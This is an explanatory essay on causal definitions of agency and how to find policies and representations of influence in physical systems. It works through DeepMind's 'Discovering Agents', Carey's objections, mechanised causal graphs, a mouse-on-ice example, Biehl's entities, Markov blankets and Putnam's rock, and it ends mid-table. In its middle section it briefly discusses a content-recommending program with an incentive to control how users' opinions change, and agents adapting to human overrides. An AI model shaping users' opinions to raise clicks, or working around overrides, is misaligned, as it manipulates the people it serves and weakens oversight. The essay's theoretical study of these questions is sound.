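# Identifying policies and representations of influence in physical systems

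## The causal definition of an agent and the two questions it leaves open

Philosophers, economists and AI researchers broadly agree that an agent is something that acts as it does because of what its actions bring about. People are the standard example, and many writers add animals, firms and some computer programs. The concept matters in AI safety because a program that competently pursues a goal may do so in ways its makers did not want. Researchers would therefore like a way to tell whether a system is an agent without assuming the answer.

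A physical description of a system is of little direct help in finding an agent in it. A complete description of a room with a cat in it would list the states of all the particles and the laws by which those states change, but it would not label anything as an agent, action or policy. The cat's paw and the curtain it pulls down obey the same equations, and the description does not mark where the cat's choosing stops and the curtain's falling begins. Finding the agent requires choosing one quantity to treat as the action, another to treat as its outcome, and some part of the system to treat as the policy, the rule that produces the action.

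In 2022 a group based mostly at DeepMind proposed a definition that allows part of this search to be done by experiment. Ryan Carey, a researcher at Oxford, soon pointed out that no one can begin the experiment on a physical system without first determining what in the system counts as a policy and which of its internal states represent the influence of its actions.

### Variables, graphs and interventions

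The definition uses causal models, which are built from variables, quantities that can take different values. *Agency from a causal perspective*, by MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, gives the example of Mr Jones, who decides whether to run his lawn sprinkler. One variable is whether he waters the lawn, and another is how green the grass is. A causal graph shows each variable as a point and draws an arrow from one variable to another if the second depends directly on the first, so here a single arrow runs from watering to greenness. A full causal model adds an equation for each variable, which gives its value from the variables with arrows into it and some random noise.

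Unlike a table of correlations, such a model predicts the effects of interventions, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* explains. An intervention sets a variable from outside and leaves the rest of the system to respond. Suppose Mr Jones waters his lawn only in droughts. A neighbour who watches will see running sprinklers next to brown grass, and might conclude that water is bad for lawns. If the neighbour switches the sprinkler on in weeks picked at random, the weather no longer determines when it runs, and the neighbour can see the true effect of watering. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* describes an intervention as a suitable causal process from outside, with no essential link to human action, so a short circuit in the valve could also serve as one. This matters for a definition of agents, which would be circular if interventions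 required an agent.

In these terms, influence is how much an action changes the probability of an outcome when an intervention sets the action. A policy is a rule that maps what a system receives to what it does. A policy for a single decision is usually called a decision rule, such as "water when the soil is dry."

Watering and greenness are object-level variables, which describe what happens in one episode. Mr Jones's watering rule is a mechanism variable, which describes how an object-level variable depends on its causes. The grass also has a mechanism, which is how its greenness responds to water. Someone could intervene on that mechanism by replanting the lawn with a hardier species.

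### The definition

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022; published in *Artificial Intelligence* in 2023) defines agents as systems that "would adapt their policy if their actions influenced the world in a different ...". A system adapts in this sense when a change in the effects of its actions causes its policy to change. Mr Jones adapts if he waters less after someone replants his lawn with the hardier grass.

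The paper first contrasts a firm with a rock. Both are well suited to an outcome, but only the firm would adapt if circumstances changed. The firm sets the price of its product to maximise profit, and if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price, it would probably charge a different one. The rock happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe. It reduces the flow of water as well as a purpose-made plug would, but it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

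So we cannot tell whether a system is an agent just from a record of what it actually does. Kenton and colleagues use the rock to argue against an earlier formal proposal by Orseau, McGill and Legg, under which a system is an agent if its behaviour can be described briefly in terms of a goal. They argue that because this proposal is based only on actual behaviour, it may wrongly classify the rock as an agent. It also works poorly when a system makes a single choice between two actions, because that behaviour already has about the shortest description possible.

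The causal definition of an agent takes the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that reasons move an agent's outputs and gives it a causal form. This required dropping causal modellers' usual assumption that mechanisms are independent, so that altering one leaves the others unchanged. For example, the relation between altitude and air temperature holds in every country, whatever the local distribution of altitudes. The assumption fails when an agent is present. If grass responded differently to water, Mr Jones would change his watering rule, so the graph needs an arrow from the grass's mechanism to the mechanism for his watering. On this approach, such arrows are the evidence of agency.

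This notion of agency is modest. Kenton and colleagues do not require a goal-directed system to be self-aware or to plan ahead, and they contrast their definition with accounts that require both.

### A mouse on ice

In the smallest worked example, a mouse starts in the middle of a row of three squares and chooses left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse moves the way it chose with probability 0.75 and slips the opposite way with probability 0.25. The cheese is in the right-hand square with probability 0.9 and in the left-hand square with probability 0.1.

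The example has three object-level variables: the mouse's choice, the square it ends up in, and whether it gets the cheese. Each has a mechanism. *Discovering when an agent is present in a system* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), DeepMind's plain-language account of the work, calls these mechanisms the policy, the iciness and the cheese distribution. The mouse sees nothing before it chooses, so its policy amounts to "go right" or "go left".

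If the mouse chooses right, it can get the cheese in two ways. It may land on the right and find the cheese there (0.75 × 0.9 = 0.675), or slip to the left and find the cheese there (0.25 × 0.1 = 0.025). The total probability is 0.70. The same calculation for choosing left gives 0.30. The difference, 0.40, is the influence of the choice on getting the cheese, and a mouse that wants cheese should go right.

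Suppose we intervene on the cheese's mechanism, so that the cheese is on the right with probability 0.1 instead of 0.9. The value of choosing right falls to 0.30. Changing the ice so that the mouse moves in its chosen direction only a quarter of the time has the same effect. In either case, a mouse that knows of the change will switch to the left, which restores the value to 0.70.

| Moves as chosen | Cheese on the right | Chance of cheese, choosing right | Chance of cheese, choosing left |
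| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 0.60 | 0.9 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| 0.50 | 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

In general, if the mouse moves as it chose with probability *p* and the cheese is on the right with probability *q*, choosing right yields cheese with probability *pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*), and the advantage of right over left is (2*p* − 1)(2*q* − 1). The best choice changes only when this product changes sign, so altering both mechanisms at once leaves the mouse going right. At *p* = 0.5 the product is zero and the choice makes no difference.

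In the row for 0.60, the ice is more slippery than it was at the start and the influence of the choice has dropped from 0.40 to 0.16, but a perfectly informed mouse still goes right. An experimenter who tried only this change would see no adaptation and might wrongly conclude that the mouse, like a rock, is not an agent. Kenton and colleagues' method therefore requires that the available interventions include some that change which policy is best.

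The definition also concerns only changes that the system can find out about. If the experimenter moves the cheese in a single trial, after the mouse has settled on its policy, the mouse will go right as before and succeed with probability 0.30. This doesn't show whether the mouse is an agent, because it had no chance to respond. The authors suggest that the mouse could find out about the change by learning over many trials in which the new arrangement holds every time.

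### Carey's two questions

In the mouse example, someone has already chosen the choice, the position and the cheese as variables and specified a mechanism for each before the experiment starts. Kenton and colleagues also supply algorithms that use interventions to identify which variables are decisions and which are goals, but these too start from a list of variables.

Carey raised the problem in a comment on the AI Alignment Forum, under zac_kenton's *Discovering Agents* (2022), the post that announced the paper. He had already written about the incentives of agents with Tom Everitt, one of the paper's authors, and in 2023 Carey, Fox and Everitt gave a conference tutorial, *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AI*. Carey granted that the definition works well on diagrams whose variables are already divided into object-level and mechanism variables. A physical system has no such division, and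 he wrote that making one requires knowing what counts as a policy, and whether anything that shapes the policy counts as a representation of influence.

His example for the policy is a spinal reflex. A hand jerks back from a hot stove because nerve circuits in the spinal cord turn a signal from the skin into a muscle contraction, without input from the brain. The reflex is a rule from what the system receives to what it does, so on a generous reading it is a policy. But on that reading nearly everything has a policy, including a pipe, which turns pressure into flow, and a curtain, which falls when tugged. If all of these have policies, having one does not distinguish agents from other systems, and the definition must rely entirely on adaptation to do so. If only some do, the definition needs a further criterion, and Carey did not think the paper had formally supplied one.

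Even the verdict on the rock depends on a choice of variables, since somebody decided to track the rock's size. MacDermott and colleagues make a similar point about Mr Jones. If his sprinkler broke, he would have no agency relative to a model that contains only the sprinkler and the grass, though he could still walk around his garden. They call the choice of variables a frame. In a physical system, the frame also includes the system's boundary, the level of detail and the timescale. *But Where do the Variables of my Causal Model come from?* observes that the variables in causal models are usually high-level concepts and not raw physics. Experiments reveal causal structure only after the variables have been chosen. Kenton and colleagues offer advice on choosing them, such as knowing how to measure and set each one, and they allow that the level of detail may affect whether one finds an agent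 at all.

More recent definitions have the same difficulty. In *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026), agency requires at least two available policies that make a difference to what happens outside the system. The paper includes a control case that moves through a series of states but has only one possible action, and its measured control over the future is exactly zero. The paper concludes that motion alone is not agency and that an agent needs an input on which one can intervene. *A Mathematical Theory of Agency and Intelligence* (2026) also starts from an action variable. It requires, among other things, that the available state not fully fix the action, and that the action help predict the next state beyond what the present state already predicts. Its example of a system with no action channel is a double pendulum, one rod swinging from the end of another. But if the "available state"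 were the complete physical state, and the laws were deterministic, the state would fix a mouse's movements as firmly as a pendulum's. The definition depends on a prior decision about which variables are the state and which is the action to distinguish the mouse from the pendulum.

Carey's other question remains even after someone has identified a policy. Many physical things respond to their surroundings. Water wears down a rock at a rate that depends on how fast it flows, and so on the width of the pipe, but few people would say that the rock takes account of the pipe. The mouse is meant to do more than respond in this way. It goes left because it has found out that going left now leads to cheese, so some state inside it has to stand for that fact and guide its choice. A representation of influence, then, is an internal state that stands for what the system's actions would bring about,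 guides the policy, and can be wrong. Carey held that a representation is the most one could hope to find inside the system, since an action cannot influence itself.

He illustrated the trouble with an ant that fights, asking whether its decision to fight comes from a representation of a desire to save its queen. The ant might fight because something in it represents the danger to the queen and the difference fighting would make. Or it might fight because a certain smell triggers a certain movement, and ants built that way left more descendants. The two could look the same from outside. Carey then asked how accurate the ant's belief about the coming battle has to be before it counts. Accuracy comes in degrees, so a definition that sorts systems into agents and non-agents would seem to need a threshold.

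Everitt replied to the examples by tracing the reflex to evolution, much as one traces a thermostat to its designers, and he agreed that the formalism relies on a division of variables. Carey was also unsure whether anyone could answer his questions formally, and added, "These questions don't seem to have objectively right or wrong answers." He thought the definition brings some conceptual clarity but shows how hard it is to identify agents more than how to do it.

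Elsewhere in the discussion of *Discovering Agents*, a co-author described the aim in terms similar to Carey's. He wrote that no algorithm can yet list all the agents in an environment, and that the main value is that one could run the experiment in principle, which keeps the thinking grounded even when nobody runs it. That is a fair defence for the mouse, because everyone can agree on what it would mean to move the cheese and watch which way the mouse goes. The experiment is less clear for the ant, because nobody has yet said which of the ant's states to change or which of its responses to count as a new policy.

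## Finding a policy when the variables are given

The mouse is an easier case than the ant because a modeller has already listed its variables and sorted them into object-level variables and mechanisms. Given these sorted variables, Kenton and colleagues can identify the policy by experiment, using a procedure they prove works under certain assumptions.

### Mechanised graphs

Kenton and colleagues use a mechanised causal graph, in which every object-level variable has exactly one mechanism, so the mouse example has six variables. An arrow runs from each mechanism to the variable it governs. Ordinary causal arrows run from the choice to the position and from the position to the cheese. Arrows may also run between mechanisms, for example from the iciness to the policy. Unlike the object-level arrows, these can form a loop. For example, two bakers might each have a pricing rule that depends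 on the other's.

The idea comes from game theory. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023), by Hammond, Fox and colleagues, adds mechanisms to diagrams of games, along with "rationality relations" that describe how the players choose their decision rules. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) explains that an arrow from the iciness to the policy in such a game expresses an assumption about the player's rationality. Kenton and colleagues dropped the labels that mark variables as decisions or utilities (the quantities an agent tries to increase) and treated the arrows as something to discover by experiment.

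An experimenter can intervene on a variable or on a mechanism. Picking the mouse up in one trial and putting it down on the left changes only its position, while roughening the floor for every trial changes a mechanism. The experimenter can observe the mouse's choice in a single trial, but measuring its policy requires counting how often it goes each way over many trials, after it has stopped learning. Measuring the policy exactly would take infinitely many trials.

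### Testing one pair of variables at a time

To find the arrows, Kenton and colleagues use a method they call leave-one-out causal discovery. Suppose we want to know whether a variable W directly affects a variable V. We hold every other variable fixed, set W first to one value and then to another, and see whether V responds. In symbols, an arrow runs from W to V if, for some choice of values,

P(V | do(Y = y, W = w)) ≠ P(V | do(Y = y, W = w′)),

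where Y stands for all the other variables and "do" marks an intervention.

If we hold the mouse's position at the right-hand square and change only its choice, the chance of cheese stays at 0.9. So no arrow runs directly from the choice to the cheese, even though the choice has a large effect through the position. An arrow does run from the iciness to the policy, since the mouse switches sides once it learns that it usually slips the opposite way. There is no arrow back, because forcing the mouse to go left every time doesn't change the ice.

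Testing all thirty ordered pairs of the six variables yields seven arrows. Two are the object-level arrows from choice to position and from position to cheese. Three connect the mechanisms to their own variables. The remaining two run from the iciness and the cheese distribution to the policy.

The proof that this step finds the right graph is one line long, because causal modellers define an arrow as the kind of dependence the test detects. But running the test can be slow. Even if each of the six variables had only two possible values, the other four could take sixteen combinations for every pair, and that number doubles with each variable added. Kenton and colleagues mention faster methods that rest on further assumptions.

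### Terminal arrows

Both the ice and the cheese affect the policy, but the mouse wants the cheese and cares about the ice only because slipping may keep it from the cheese. To separate goals from means, the experimenter cuts some object-level connections. Kenton and colleagues call this a structural mechanism intervention, which changes a variable's mechanism so that the variable no longer depends on its object-level causes. If the mouse moves as it chose only half the time, its position no longer depends on its choice. If the cheese is equally likely to be in either square, whether the mouse gets it no longer depends on the mouse's position. The mouse can learn about these changes because they are changes to mechanisms.

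An arrow from W's mechanism to V's mechanism is terminal (a "terminal edge" in the paper's wording) if both of these hold:

- V's mechanism still responds to W's mechanism after the experimenter has cut W off from everything W directly affects.
- V's mechanism stops responding to W's mechanism after the experimenter has cut V off from everything V directly affects.

The arrow from the cheese distribution to the policy is terminal. Getting the cheese affects nothing else in the graph, so it has no effects to cut. If the floor is so slippery that the mouse's choice doesn't affect its position, the mouse has no reason to respond to where the cheese is. The arrow from the iciness to the policy is not terminal, because once the cheese is equally likely to be in either square, a change in the ice gives the mouse no reason to change its policy.

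Checking that V stops responding is necessary because mechanisms can depend on one another without any agent choosing them. Kenton and colleagues discuss a program that recommends content to maximize the clicks predicted by a model of the user. If engineers built the model from records of past clicks, a change in how people react to recommended content would change the model's predictions. So an arrow runs from the mechanism for people's opinions to the mechanism for predicted clicks. But predicted clicks are not a decision. They affect nothing further in the graph, so there are no effects to cut, the dependence remains, and the arrow is not terminal.

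That arrow still matters because another runs from the mechanism for predicted clicks to the program's policy, which completes a path from how recommendations change people to what the program recommends. An earlier paper by Everitt, Carey and others used a diagram without mechanisms to argue that such a program has no incentive to control how its users' opinions change. Kenton and colleagues point out that the diagram doesn't show how the model of the user was obtained, and that the argument fails under the common method. They conclude that this kind of analysis is reliable only if no mechanism other than a decision rule has incoming arrows.

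### From arrows to agents

The last step labels the variables. If a terminal arrow runs from W's mechanism to V's, V is a decision and W is a utility. Every other variable is a chance variable. Decisions and utilities linked by terminal arrows belong to the same agent. The mouse's graph has one terminal arrow, from the cheese distribution to the policy, so the choice is a decision, getting the cheese is a utility and the position is a chance variable. A chain of three variables with no arrows between their mechanisms contains no agent.

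This partly answers Carey's question about policies. A pipe has a mechanism that turns pressure into flow, but a mechanism counts as a policy only if a terminal arrow leads into it. The modeler has to list the mechanisms, but doesn't have to decide in advance that the mouse's is a policy and the pipe's is not.

Kenton and colleagues also give an algorithm for the reverse translation, from a game diagram with labelled decisions to a mechanised graph. The algorithm draws an arrow from a variable's mechanism to a decision rule whenever that mechanism could affect which rule is best. They describe the mechanised graph as a physical representation of a system and the game diagram as a decision-theoretic one. The word "physical" is loose here, because the mechanised graph already includes a node for the mouse's policy before the experiment begins.

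### What the correctness theorem assumes

The procedure will find a decision under fairly mild conditions. The graph must include the agent's goal or an intermediate step towards it, and this must matter enough to the agent to shape its behaviour. The experimenter must be able to change which policy is best, in a way that the agent can respond to. But under these conditions alone, the procedure may also label things as decisions when they are not. Kenton and colleagues need five assumptions to rule this out.

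| Assumption | In plain words | What it presupposes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Separate agents | Every decision affects a utility of the agent who makes it, each agent's decisions and utilities link up, and no two agents share a utility | Agents with goals |
| Best choices | Whatever the experimenter changes, every agent picks the decision rules with the highest expected utility in every situation, given what the others do | Rational agents who know what has changed |
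| Fixed tie-breaks | Among equally good rules, an agent always picks the one that comes first in a fixed order | Rational agents who never switch without a reason |
| Only decisions respond for a purpose | Terminal arrows lead only into the mechanisms of decisions | A distinction between decisions and everything else |
| Full control | The experimenter can make any variable depend on its direct causes in any definite way | Nothing about rationality, though agents must be able to learn of the change |

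The theorem shows that if a system is a game played by agents who satisfy all five assumptions, the procedure recovers the correct diagram of that game and so identifies the agents correctly. It does not show that whatever the procedure labels as an agent in a system nobody understands yet really is one. The fourth assumption excludes the case a sceptic would most like to know about, in which something responds just as a decision would but isn't one.

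A real mouse could easily break the rule about ties. Suppose it keeps heading for whichever side usually has the cheese, even on a floor so slippery that its choice makes no difference. This habit doesn't lose it any cheese, but its policy still responds to the cheese after the experimenter has cut the link between its choice and its position. The procedure would therefore no longer classify the arrow as terminal, and would fail to identify the mouse as an agent.

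Kenton and colleagues consider the separate-agents assumption their most restrictive, and they give two examples that violate it. In one, a human and a robot share a utility, and the robot has to learn what the human wants by watching the human. The procedure assigns all their decisions to one agent. In the other, the first agent's choice affects only the second agent's utility, and the second agent's choice affects the first agent's utility. Someone known for always suing trespassers is in roughly this position. Each lawsuit may gain her nothing, but her rule of always suing keeps trespassers away. The procedure labels her choice a chance variable because her rule affects her utility only through other people's rules.

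Their ranking makes sense for a modeller who already knows that the system contains capable agents and wants to represent them correctly. Carey wants to find out whether anything in the system chooses at all, so for him the assumption of best choices is the stronger one.

### Two rounds of a bandit

When Everitt conceded to Carey that the method relies on a division of variables, he added that he and his co-authors should have highlighted an appendix, which he said gives a "natural partition" from just the object-level variables of a repeated game. The appendix uses a bandit algorithm, a learner that repeatedly chooses among options, called arms, with unknown rewards.

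Kenton and colleagues start with a learner that pulls an arm and receives a reward in each of two rounds, where the arm affects the reward. They then give each of these four variables a mechanism. The learner's second-round policy depends on its first-round pull and reward, so arrows run from both to that policy.

The next step is to marginalise the first-round arm and reward, which means removing them from the graph. Any effect that passed through a removed variable becomes a direct arrow. The first-round odds affected the first-round reward, which affected the second-round policy, so an arrow now runs from the first-round odds to the second-round policy.

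Finally, they merge the two policies into one variable and the two sets of odds into another. They observe the merged policy by observing the second-round policy, and set it by setting both policies. The result is an ordinary one-round graph with an arrow from the odds to the policy. They mark the arrow as terminal because the reward affects nothing further. Under the labelling rule, the arm is a decision and the reward is a utility.

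A small example shows what the final arrow means. Suppose arm A pays out with probability 0.8 and arm B with probability 0.2. The learner starts with A, stays with it if it pays and otherwise switches. It will choose A in the second round with probability 0.8. If we swap the odds in both rounds, this probability falls to 0.2. If we swap them only in the second round, it stays at 0.8, because the learner makes its second choice before it can observe the change.

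A learner this crude would also leave A after a loss if both arms had the same low chance of reward, even though switching would gain it nothing. The assumption about ties rules out such switching. The two rounds are best read as a stand-in for a long run of play in which the learner's behaviour has time to settle.

Everitt's answer gives some content to the division between object-level variables and mechanisms. Object-level variables are the things that happen in a single round, and mechanisms describe how those variables depend on their causes from round to round. An experimenter can apply this criterion to a slot machine or a laboratory mouse, but the modeller still has to say where one round ends and the next begins, and that the first and second pulls are instances of the same variable. The division also appears only after the modeller has marginalised out the episode in which the learning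 took place. Before that step, the graph contains arrows from events to a mechanism, which the definition of a mechanised graph does not allow, and the discovery algorithm would reject it with an error.

### The same mouse with and without mechanisms

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) objects that the earlier paper never defines what makes a variable a mechanism. The objection deserves some weight because MacDermott and Everitt co-wrote both papers. The 2024 paper gives the example of a mouse that sees whether cheese is to its left or right and then moves towards it or away, and draws this once with mechanism variables and once without. It argues that the earlier paper's procedure finds an agent only in the first drawing, although the two are essentially the same causal model. The 2024 paper's own measure of goal-directedness needs no mechanism variables,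 but the paper concedes that this measure also depends heavily on which variables one chooses.

The algorithm checks that every variable has exactly one mechanism and reports an error if not, so the drawing without mechanisms is arguably not a valid input. Excluding it keeps the algorithm consistent, but the modeller must still supply the mechanisms.

The problem is sharper when a modeller has to decide which side of the division to put a variable on, because the same movement can then count as following a policy or as changing one. Suppose the cheese moves from right to left and the mouse follows it. If the cheese's location is an object-level variable that the mouse sees before choosing, the mouse still has the same policy of going to the cheese. If the location is a setting that holds for a whole series of trials, the mouse's policy has changed from going right to going left.

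By the criterion from repeated rounds, we can check whether the cheese's location varies between trials or stays the same. But if an experimenter moves the cheese every fifty trials, the answer depends on how many trials we consider. Within a block of fifty, the location is part of a mechanism, and a mouse that learns it has adapted. Over a thousand trials, the location varies, and the mouse has a single unchanging policy of finding out where the cheese is in the current block and then going there. Both descriptions are accurate, and the experiment gives no reason to prefer either.

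Researchers in this field have mislabelled policies without noticing. Kenton and colleagues explain that an earlier diagram by Langlois and Everitt, of agents whose actions a human can override, treated the agent's decision rule as an object-level variable. A reader might therefore think the agent sees each override before it acts. The agent actually sees only the state of its environment, and its rule depends on how overrides work in general. The distinction matters because an agent that has adapted to being overridden differs from one that knows it is about to be overridden. More recent work still takes the division between mechanisms and object-level variables as given. The definition in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) assumes a one-to-one correspondence between them.

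A commenter on Kenton and colleagues' forum post argues that a mechanism is purely a product of the modeller's imagination if nobody can intervene on it and the only way to observe it is through the variable it governs. The paper advises having a clear way to measure and set every mechanism. An experimenter can do both for the ice and the cheese, but can only measure a mouse's policy, by counting its choices, and can't easily install a new rule in its head. With one mouse this isn't much of a problem, because finding the arrows into the policy only requires setting the other mechanisms. But if two mice compete for the same cheese, the method requires holding one mouse's policy fixed while testing the other. The experimenter might have to train one of them to follow a set rule, or replace it with a mechanical mouse.

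### Changes of policy within an episode

In the repeated-round picture, the mouse learns between trials and follows a fixed policy within each one. The same commenter on Kenton and colleagues' post calls this assumption "dangerously ignorant" for agents that can reflect and plan explicitly. People can change their policy in response to a single event. For instance, a driver who has a near miss while overtaking might decide not to overtake again on that journey. Others who know that people can do this will take it into account. The commenter would therefore allow arrows from object-level events to mechanisms.

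Any change of policy within an episode can be described as part of a longer rule that depends on what has happened so far. For example, we could say the driver was following the rule "overtake until you have a near miss, then stop" all along. But then the near miss did not change the driver's policy, and we have to look for adaptation between journeys. If we treated a whole human life as one episode, each person would have one very long rule and would never adapt to anything.

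The defender could instead shorten the episodes, so that the near miss falls between two of them. The driver then does adapt, but this requires an arrow from an event to a mechanism, like the arrows in the bandit graph before the marginalising step. The finished formalism forbids such arrows, so the commenter is right about the formalism. The definition itself still holds, because it only requires that a change in the effects of an action lead to a change of policy, by any route. But whether the driver adapts during the journey depends on where the modeller puts the boundaries between episodes, and the method doesn't specify where they should go.

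### Systems that never repeat

Many physical systems do nothing that looks like a repeated game. Most Pacific salmon spawn once and die. A country may face a particular choice about going to war only once. Such cases have no earlier rounds to remove or merge.

We could study many salmon instead of many rounds, but a salmon that dies after spawning cannot use what it learned to spawn differently next time. If salmon in different rivers spawn in ways that suit those rivers, this may be because of which ancestors survived, so it would not show that any individual salmon had adapted.

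People don't need repetition, because someone can tell them what has changed, which Kenton and colleagues note is easy to do in ordinary language. A commuter who hears that a bridge has closed will take another road the first time. But hearing the news is an event within the episode, so one modeller may say that the commuter has changed her policy, and another that she has kept her old policy of avoiding any road she hears is closed.

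Even when there are rounds, the bandit derivation starts with variables that already include "arm" and "reward", which a physical description of a gambler at a slot machine would not provide.

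## Finding a policy when only the physics is given

A policy is a mathematical function, which assigns an output to each input. A lump of metal or brain tissue is not a function, so what must be true of it for it to have a policy?

### Behaviour, structure and function

The "policy" of a wall thermostat can mean three things. It can mean a regularity in the thermostat's behaviour, namely that the heating comes on when the room is cold. It can mean the physical structure that produces this regularity, a strip of two metals that expand at different rates, so that the strip bends as the room cools and closes an electrical contact. Or it can mean an abstract function that assigns "on" to temperatures below 19 degrees and "off" to all others.

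In a room that never gets colder than 20 degrees, a working thermostat and one with a snapped metal strip behave identically, though only the working one would turn on the heating in a cold spell. So past behaviour does not determine the function. The function doesn't determine the structure either, because a chip with a sensor could switch at the same temperature. In a trained neural network, the structure is the weights, the numbers that set how strongly each unit affects others. If an engineer swaps two units in the same layer along with all their connections, the list of weights changes but every output stays the same.

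The causal definition of an agent needs both the structure and the function. An experimenter can set a policy only by changing the structure, for example by bending a thermostat's strip or rewriting some weights. But the function determines whether the policy has changed. A thermostat whose strip is replaced with a chip has the same policy if it still switches at 19 degrees. So a reasonable first answer is that a system has a policy if it contains a structure that realises a function from its inputs to its outputs. We then have to define its inputs and outputs, and what "realises" means.

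### Where the system ends

We can identify a system's inputs only after deciding what is outside it. If we draw the boundary around the metal strip, the input is the temperature of the room and the output is whether the contact is closed. If we include the furnace, the output is heat. If we draw it around the whole house, the input is the weather, and the temperature of the room becomes an internal state.

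In *Formal approaches to a definition of agents*, Biehl (2018) tries to find an agent's boundary from the laws of a simple world. His worlds have finitely many variables that change in discrete steps under fixed laws. A well-known example is the Game of Life, a grid of black and white cells in which each cell's colour depends on its own previous colour and those of its neighbours. Biehl treats an agent as an entity within a strictly larger system, with perceptions, actions and goals.

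Biehl takes an entity to be a pattern of particular values at particular places and times. Biehl argues that the simplest approach, labelling some of the variables "agent" and the rest "environment", will not work in general because of patterns like the glider, a small arrangement of cells that travels across the grid. After several steps, the glider has left all the cells it started in. If the grid had started differently, the glider might have been somewhere else or not have existed. Animals also replace the molecules they are made of.

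That allows far too many entities, such as half a glider together with a motionless block on the other side of the grid. Biehl's tentative solution is that every part of an entity must make every other part more probable. However we divide a pattern *x* into parts *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, it must be true that

P(*x*) > P(*x*₁) × … × P(*x*ₙ).

For example, suppose a pattern has two halves, and each half occurs in one history out of a hundred. If they were independent, they would occur together in one history out of ten thousand. If they actually occur together in one out of two hundred, the pattern is fifty times as common as expected by chance. A soap bubble also passes this test, since half a bubble lasts only a split second while a whole one can last minutes. Biehl accepts this because he wants to find all the entities first and then ask which are agents.

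He defines actions by comparing possible histories. An entity acts at a given moment if, in another possible history, an entity occupies the same variables at that moment, everything outside it is the same, and the two entities differ at the next step. Nothing in the surroundings could then have indicated which of the two would happen. He defines perceptions by grouping together surroundings that have the same effect on the entity. If two of three possible surroundings give the entity the same chances of entering each of its next states, and the third gives it different chances, the entity can have two perceptions.

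These definitions supply inputs and outputs, but they are permissive. Two stones could be in the same place in identical surroundings but moving at different speeds, so they would be in different places a moment later. If stones are entities, this counts as an action. Biehl calls his definition of action deliberately weak, relies on the choice of entities to make it selective, and does not define goals. His way of choosing entities is also a problem because, in the tiny worlds he worked through, it produced overlapping entities, and then there is more than one way to sort the surroundings into perceptions.

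### Markov blankets

Some researchers look for the boundary with Markov blankets. A Markov blanket is a set of variables that screens the inside of a system from its outside. Once we know the values of the blanket, learning about the inside tells us nothing more about the outside:

P(inside, outside | blanket) = P(inside | blanket) × P(outside | blanket).

The idea comes from statistics, where it simplifies calculations on graphs of variables. It became prominent in the study of life and mind through the free energy principle, developed by the neuroscientist Karl Friston and colleagues. According to this principle, self-organising systems act in ways that minimise free energy, which roughly measures how badly a model fits what the system senses. Work in this tradition often treats the blanket as the real boundary of an organism or a mind.

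Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues (2021), in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, argue that this treats two different ideas as one. A Pearl blanket, which they name after the computer scientist Judea Pearl, is a property of a scientist's model. A Friston blanket is supposed to be a boundary in the world. They think the success of Pearl blankets in statistics gives no support to Friston blankets. Anyone who wants to use blankets to settle where an organism ends must add metaphysical premises, and the answer then depends mostly on those premises.

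For example, the position of the mouse on the ice is a Markov blanket between its choice and the cheese, because once we know which square the mouse is in, also knowing its choice doesn't help us predict whether it gets the cheese. The position is a blanket only because the modeller drew a graph with these three variables, not because it is a boundary like the mouse's skin. A graph that included the mouse's whiskers and muscles would have other blankets.

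Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022), in *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, accept the distinction but see a continuum from blankets as tools to blankets as real boundaries. Even if they are right, someone must choose the variables before looking for a blanket. Biehl points out that Friston's 2013 formulation picks out a structure at each moment, but when several structures collide, it does not determine which later structure is the same one as before.

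None of this is a serious obstacle for an object like a thermostat, since we can choose a boundary, state it, and continue.

### Putnam's rock

With a boundary in place, we need to know when a physical system realises a given function. It might seem enough to label the system's states so that they follow one another as the function requires. The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that on this standard every ordinary object realises every finite automaton, a machine with a finite number of states and a table of which state follows which. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, reconstructs the argument, which begins with machines that have no inputs:

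1. A system implements an automaton over a period if we can match its physical states to the automaton's states so that the matched states follow one another as the table requires.
2. An ordinary object is never in exactly the same total state twice. Putnam's reason is that radiation from some natural clock always reaches it.
3. We can therefore divide any period into intervals in which the object's states do not overlap. Seven minutes of a rock's existence give us seven sets of states, *s*₁ to *s*₇.
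4. We may treat any collection of physical states as a single state. Suppose the automaton alternates between A and B. We can define A as "*s*₁ or *s*₃ or *s*₅ or *s*₇" and B as "*s*₂ or *s*₄ or *s*₆".
5. The rock has then gone through ABABABA, as the table requires. The same method works for any other object and any other automaton without inputs.

John Searle similarly argued that his wall could be seen as running the word processor WordStar. If this were right, we could give a rock any policy we liked, and saying that a thermostat has one would mean nothing. Giunti (2017) considers both arguments clearly flawed but thinks they show that we badly need a precise account of what it is to realise a computation.

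Many readers will want to reject the fourth step, because "*s*₁ or *s*₃ or *s*₅ or *s*₇" looks like an artificial state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* describes a response of this kind by Peter Godfrey-Smith, who requires grouped states to be physically similar. Chalmers doesn't respond this way, because he doubts there is an objective line between natural and unnatural states.

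He rejects the first step instead. That step requires only that the right state followed on this occasion, whereas he thinks an implementation must satisfy what he calls strong conditionals: if the system were in a given state, it would go into the right next state, however it had got there. This must also hold for states and inputs that never occurred. Putnam did argue that each state of the rock determines the next, but his calculation also used information about outside influences during the next interval, so if a cloud had covered the sun, the rock might have gone into a different state.

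### A rock and a lamp

A push-button lamp shows the difference. It has two states, off and on, and two inputs, press and no press. Pressing the button changes the state, and otherwise the lamp stays as it is.

Suppose a rock starts at 10 degrees and warms by one degree an hour in the morning sun, and we count a tap on the rock as a press. Someone taps it in the first and third hours but not in the second or fourth. A lamp that was off at the start and received these inputs would go on, stay on, go off and stay off. So we label 10 degrees "off", 11 and 12 degrees "on", and 13 and 14 degrees "off".

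| Rock's temperature and label | What happened | Next label | If the input had been different | Lamp's next state | Rock's next label |
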